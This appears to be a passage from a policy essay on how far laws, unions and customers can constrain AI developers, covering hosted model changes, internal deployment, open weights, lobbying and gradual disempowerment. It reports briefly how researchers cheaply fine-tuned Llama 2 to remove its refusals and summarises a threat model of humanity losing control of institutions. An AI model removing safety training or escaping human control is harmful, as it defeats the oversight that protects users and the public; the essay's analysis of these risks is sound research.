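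Developers also control their prices. In 2026, Anthropic stopped customers from using flat-rate Claude subscriptions to run outside tools such as OpenClaw, which keeps AI agents working around the clock, and required them to pay by usage instead. Anthropic said its subscriptions were not designed for such heavy use and that computing capacity was limited, which is a reasonable commercial explanation. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had by then joined OpenAI, tried and failed to change Anthropic's mind, according to HotNews' *Anthropic a trântit ușa în nas aplicațiilor ca OpenClaw*, which relays an Axios report.

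A customer can avoid most of this by running its own copy of a downloadable model. The customer then decides when the model changes, and Facchini accepts that an ordinary audit works in that case. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes a similar argument about governments, since no supplier can withdraw weights that a government already holds. The paper goes too far in claiming that open models have caught up with the best closed ones, so a hospital that runs its own model may have to accept a weaker one. It also has to pay for computers, security and staff.

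Contracts and laws are a cheaper remedy. The teachers' union already has terms covering notice of new features in schools. A law could set a minimum notice period for every hosted model and, as Facchini proposes, require each response to identify the version that produced it. The insurer's union could then insist on new tests whenever the version changed.

### Models that stay inside the company

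Customers have no leverage over a model that isn't for sale. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it. Delaney and colleagues expect that developers may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too.

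An internal model can also be riskier than the public version. Developers often use variants without the usual refusals, and may let them read private code, change experimental software or start training runs. A fault in an internal model could affect the next model, which the public will eventually use.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared how the EU, California, New York and a proposed federal law treat internal use. It is often unclear whether the rules apply. California and New York, for example, expect developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the EU law's coverage of internal use an open question. The rules also suit models that change in distinct releases better than internal models, which a company may adjust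 continuously. Regulators also need to know that a model exists before they can ask about it.

Some rules cover developers' internal use of their models. The summaries that large developers must send California are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developers specify. Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for a developer's safety plan and leaves much of the content of these reports to the developer. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, the level at which the main duties begin. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to describe how they have used a model to develop or test other models.

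Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires independent audits, which California and New York do not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, 2026). If auditors are allowed to examine internal use, the state will no longer depend entirely on the developer's description of it.

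Developers can keep internal models secret largely because the law allows it. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to monitoring data. Inspectors at AI developers would see valuable research, but regulators already see such research at drug companies, which have to submit detailed trial protocols before testing begins. Until the law changes, the developer's own employees are best placed to object to internal use, because they use the model.

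### Copies that nobody can recall

Once a model's weights are public, pressure on the developer has little effect on copies people have already downloaded, though the licence may still forbid certain uses. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Llama, a downloadable model from Meta, into a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised, but it could not revoke the researchers' access to the model.

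Safety training is also easy to remove. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used a single graphics processor and less than $200 to retrain the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The retrained model refused about 1% of the harmful requests they tried. Safety training may be harder to remove from newer models, but anyone who has the weights can keep trying without the developer noticing.

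Developers can therefore do more before release. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing material, although it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Such filtering works best for narrow subjects. A developer can hardly remove everything that might help an employer monitor staff or an insurer refuse claims.

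Later rules can still reach many users of open models, since most organisations don't want to run their own servers. They use a hosting company, which a regulator can identify and fine. Hosts also drop models for their own reasons. Together AI, the host in Facchini's study, withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service in May 2026, even though the weights remained available elsewhere. Employers and public bodies must still follow employment and privacy law, whichever copy of a model they run. Rules are hardest to enforce against people who run a model in private and intend to break the law.

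A developer's loss of control can also help those who depend on its model. A hospital that has stored the weights can keep using the model if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or receives an order from its government. The hospital in Lyon that lost Fable in June 2026 would have benefited from a model nobody could withdraw.

### How companies shape the rules

A regulator's power over developers depends on laws that developers can influence. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position even in a democracy. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can't order the company to invest and hire. It has to make investment attractive, because voters punish governments when jobs disappear. Companies therefore have structural power, meaning that officials consider their needs even without lobbying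 or threats.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, applies similar reasoning to rivalry between countries. A government that regards AI as a source of national strength has reason to rely on its leading companies and avoid constraining them. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, describe governments deregulating AI to stay competitive while industry warns that strict rules will drive development elsewhere. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, draws on the political economist Susan Strange to argue that whoever controls finance, computing infrastructure and technical standards sets the conditions under which everyone else operates.

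Lindblom's theory has trouble explaining why business sometimes loses. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) offers an answer by comparing how several countries regulated corporate takeovers. Managers usually got their way when the subject was technical and few voters cared about it. Legislators and journalists deferred to managers' expertise, and working groups that the public ignored worked out much of the detail. Once an issue became prominent, politicians had more to gain from opposing business, and expertise and access mattered less.

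The fight over state AI laws fits Culpepper's argument fairly well. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban was a form of federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups objected, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters later tried and failed to add preemption to that year's defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that couldn't repeal state AI laws by itself, but directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding.

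Companies had more success in shaping the details of California's law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after the tech industry lobbied them. An earlier version would eventually have required independent audits. Few voters would have known whether the bill included this requirement, and the final law omits it.

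The AI industry has spent heavily on lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. In early 2026, six companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, employed 307 lobbyists, or more than one for every two members of Congress, as Fortune (2026) calculated. From April to June, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to CNBC figures cited by Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

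Election spending is larger. Meta set aside $65 million in 2026 to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is half of what all the lobbyists earned from AI work the year before. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

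These sums show effort, and the test of influence applies to companies as much as to unions. Companies may lobby most when they expect to lose. But money can also affect legislators who never meet a lobbyist, since one who saw Bores attacked may decide not to sponsor a similar bill. That effect is hard to measure for the same reason Lukes found it hard to study demands that people never make.

Governments also depend on the industry for expertise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, supports letting companies design their own safeguards and having public bodies check them. By publication, one of the report's writers had moved to Anthropic, an adviser had moved to OpenAI, and another writer had joined the state office that receives the incident reports. Regulators and companies draw staff from the same small group of people, though this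 doesn't show that anyone softened the report.

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was circulating its own draft federal law. It would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside review, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would also override some state laws on the same subjects, though Anthropic has said it will rewrite that wording. The government could block a model only over a near-term risk that arises from a short list of causes and is on the scale that California's law defines as catastrophic, and only the Commerce Department could ask a judge for the block. These limits would give developers the due process that Anthropic lacked in June, but they would also make it much harder for the government to stop a release. Anthropic was recently subject to such an order, so it isn't a neutral judge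 of how hard that should be.

The states have been harder to deter than Lindblom might have expected. Nine months after California passed its law, Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the US AI market. A developer can threaten to put its next office elsewhere, but it can't easily give up that many customers. OpenAI has endorsed the matching state laws as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The endorsement probably means, to some extent, both that the states won and that the laws require little that OpenAI wasn't already doing. Illinois and California also bar their cities from regulating frontier models, so a city can't adopt stricter rules than its state.

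### If employers no longer need the workers

Workers have power over an employer because the employer needs their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

1. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and cooperate.
2. AI will become able to replace people in almost all of these roles, at lower cost.
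3. Competition will push companies and governments to make the replacement, since those that refuse will fall behind.
4. As institutions need people less, people will have less ability to influence them, whether by striking, spending or voting.
5. Losses in one area will make it harder to resist losses in another. A company that no longer needs workers can use its profits to influence the government that might have protected them.

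They conclude that humanity could gradually and permanently lose control of its institutions, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The first premise is close to Emerson's theory and has good historical support. Governments that rely on oil revenue, for example, need less from taxpayers and often concede less to them. But the premise leaves out influence that people keep for other reasons. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies rarely ignore them, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that voting rights are only secure while a government needs its citizens' cooperation. That claim is harder to test, since no government has yet been able to do without such cooperation.

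Developers provide some of the best evidence for the second premise. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. People still chose what to build and checked the results, so the figure doesn't show that AI did 90% of the engineers' work. But Reis attributes AI workers' bargaining power to high demand for scarce talent, and a model that can do more of the research makes that talent less scarce.

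When AI does part of a developer's work, employees' power depends less on how much AI does than on whether the company can finish its projects without them. Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 engineers go on strike. If the engineers do all the work, the company loses up to 40% of its output. If AI agents do three-quarters of the work, the same strike affects only 10%. But the 40 strikers could still stop the project if the remaining quarter includes a step that only they can perform, such as deciding whether a training run has gone wrong.

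Studies of workers outside the AI companies have reached different results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both studies use data from before the far more capable models of 2026. If the American pattern continues, unions may keep their current members for some time while employers hire fewer people to replace them.

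Most workers would have little collective power even without AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unions represented about 11% of employees in the United States in 2024, and about 7% in the private sector. Collective agreements cover roughly half of employees in Germany and nearly all in France, where the government extends many agreements to employers that did not sign them. An American claims handler is therefore unlikely to have a union that could negotiate over an AI model, even if the handler would be hard to replace.

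Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. Herrera agrees that greater capability makes higher productivity possible but doesn't guarantee it, because organisations also have to redesign how they work. Herrera offers a conceptual framework and doesn't test this claim, but the pattern is familiar. A hospital that buys a capable model still has to change its records, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

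If this is right, workers and institutions have more leverage than one would expect from the latest model's abilities. A hospital needs its nurses to explain how discharge works in practice before it can automate it, much as the factories Crozier studied needed their maintenance workers. Regulators and buyers also get more time to set conditions. But people who can slow a change can't always improve it. A new company can also design its work around AI from the start, with no existing staff to consult.

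The extra time is also unevenly spread. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between how well AI performs on tasks with answers a computer can check and how well it performs on open-ended ones. Much of programming can be checked this way, and AI companies adopt their own tools faster than hospitals adopt them. The engineers who could most directly influence a release may therefore lose their leverage before nurses and teachers do.

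This reply is mainly about pace, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even if the change is slow. If AI eventually replaces most labour, slow adoption only postpones the problem. The delay still matters because workers could use it to win legal rights that don't depend on how badly an employer needs them.

### Which limits could the law remove?

| Limit | What law or organisation could change | What follows from the technology |
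|---|---|---|
| Changes to hosted models | Notice periods, version labels, a right to keep a version for a fixed time | Whoever runs the servers can change the model |
| Internal deployment | Clear reporting duties, audits, inspectors on site | Software can run on company servers with few outward signs |
| Released weights | Tests before release, duties on hosts and deployers | Nobody can recall every copy |
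| Companies' influence over rules | Public expertise, open drafting, some limits on political money | Very little |
| Replacement of labour | Wider union coverage, compulsory human review, rights to consultation | A strike costs an employer less if a model can do the work |

Some of the legal remedies would be difficult to pass or enforce. In the United States, the Supreme Court has held since 2010 that the government can't cap independent political spending by companies, so stricter limits would probably need a new ruling or a constitutional amendment. A right to keep an old version of a model would take up developers' computing capacity and could keep a known security flaw in use.

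The technical limits mostly mean that people have to act before the weights are public and while employers still need the work. A legal right can outlast that need. For example, a German works council can block monitoring software even if every employee it represents would be easy to replace.
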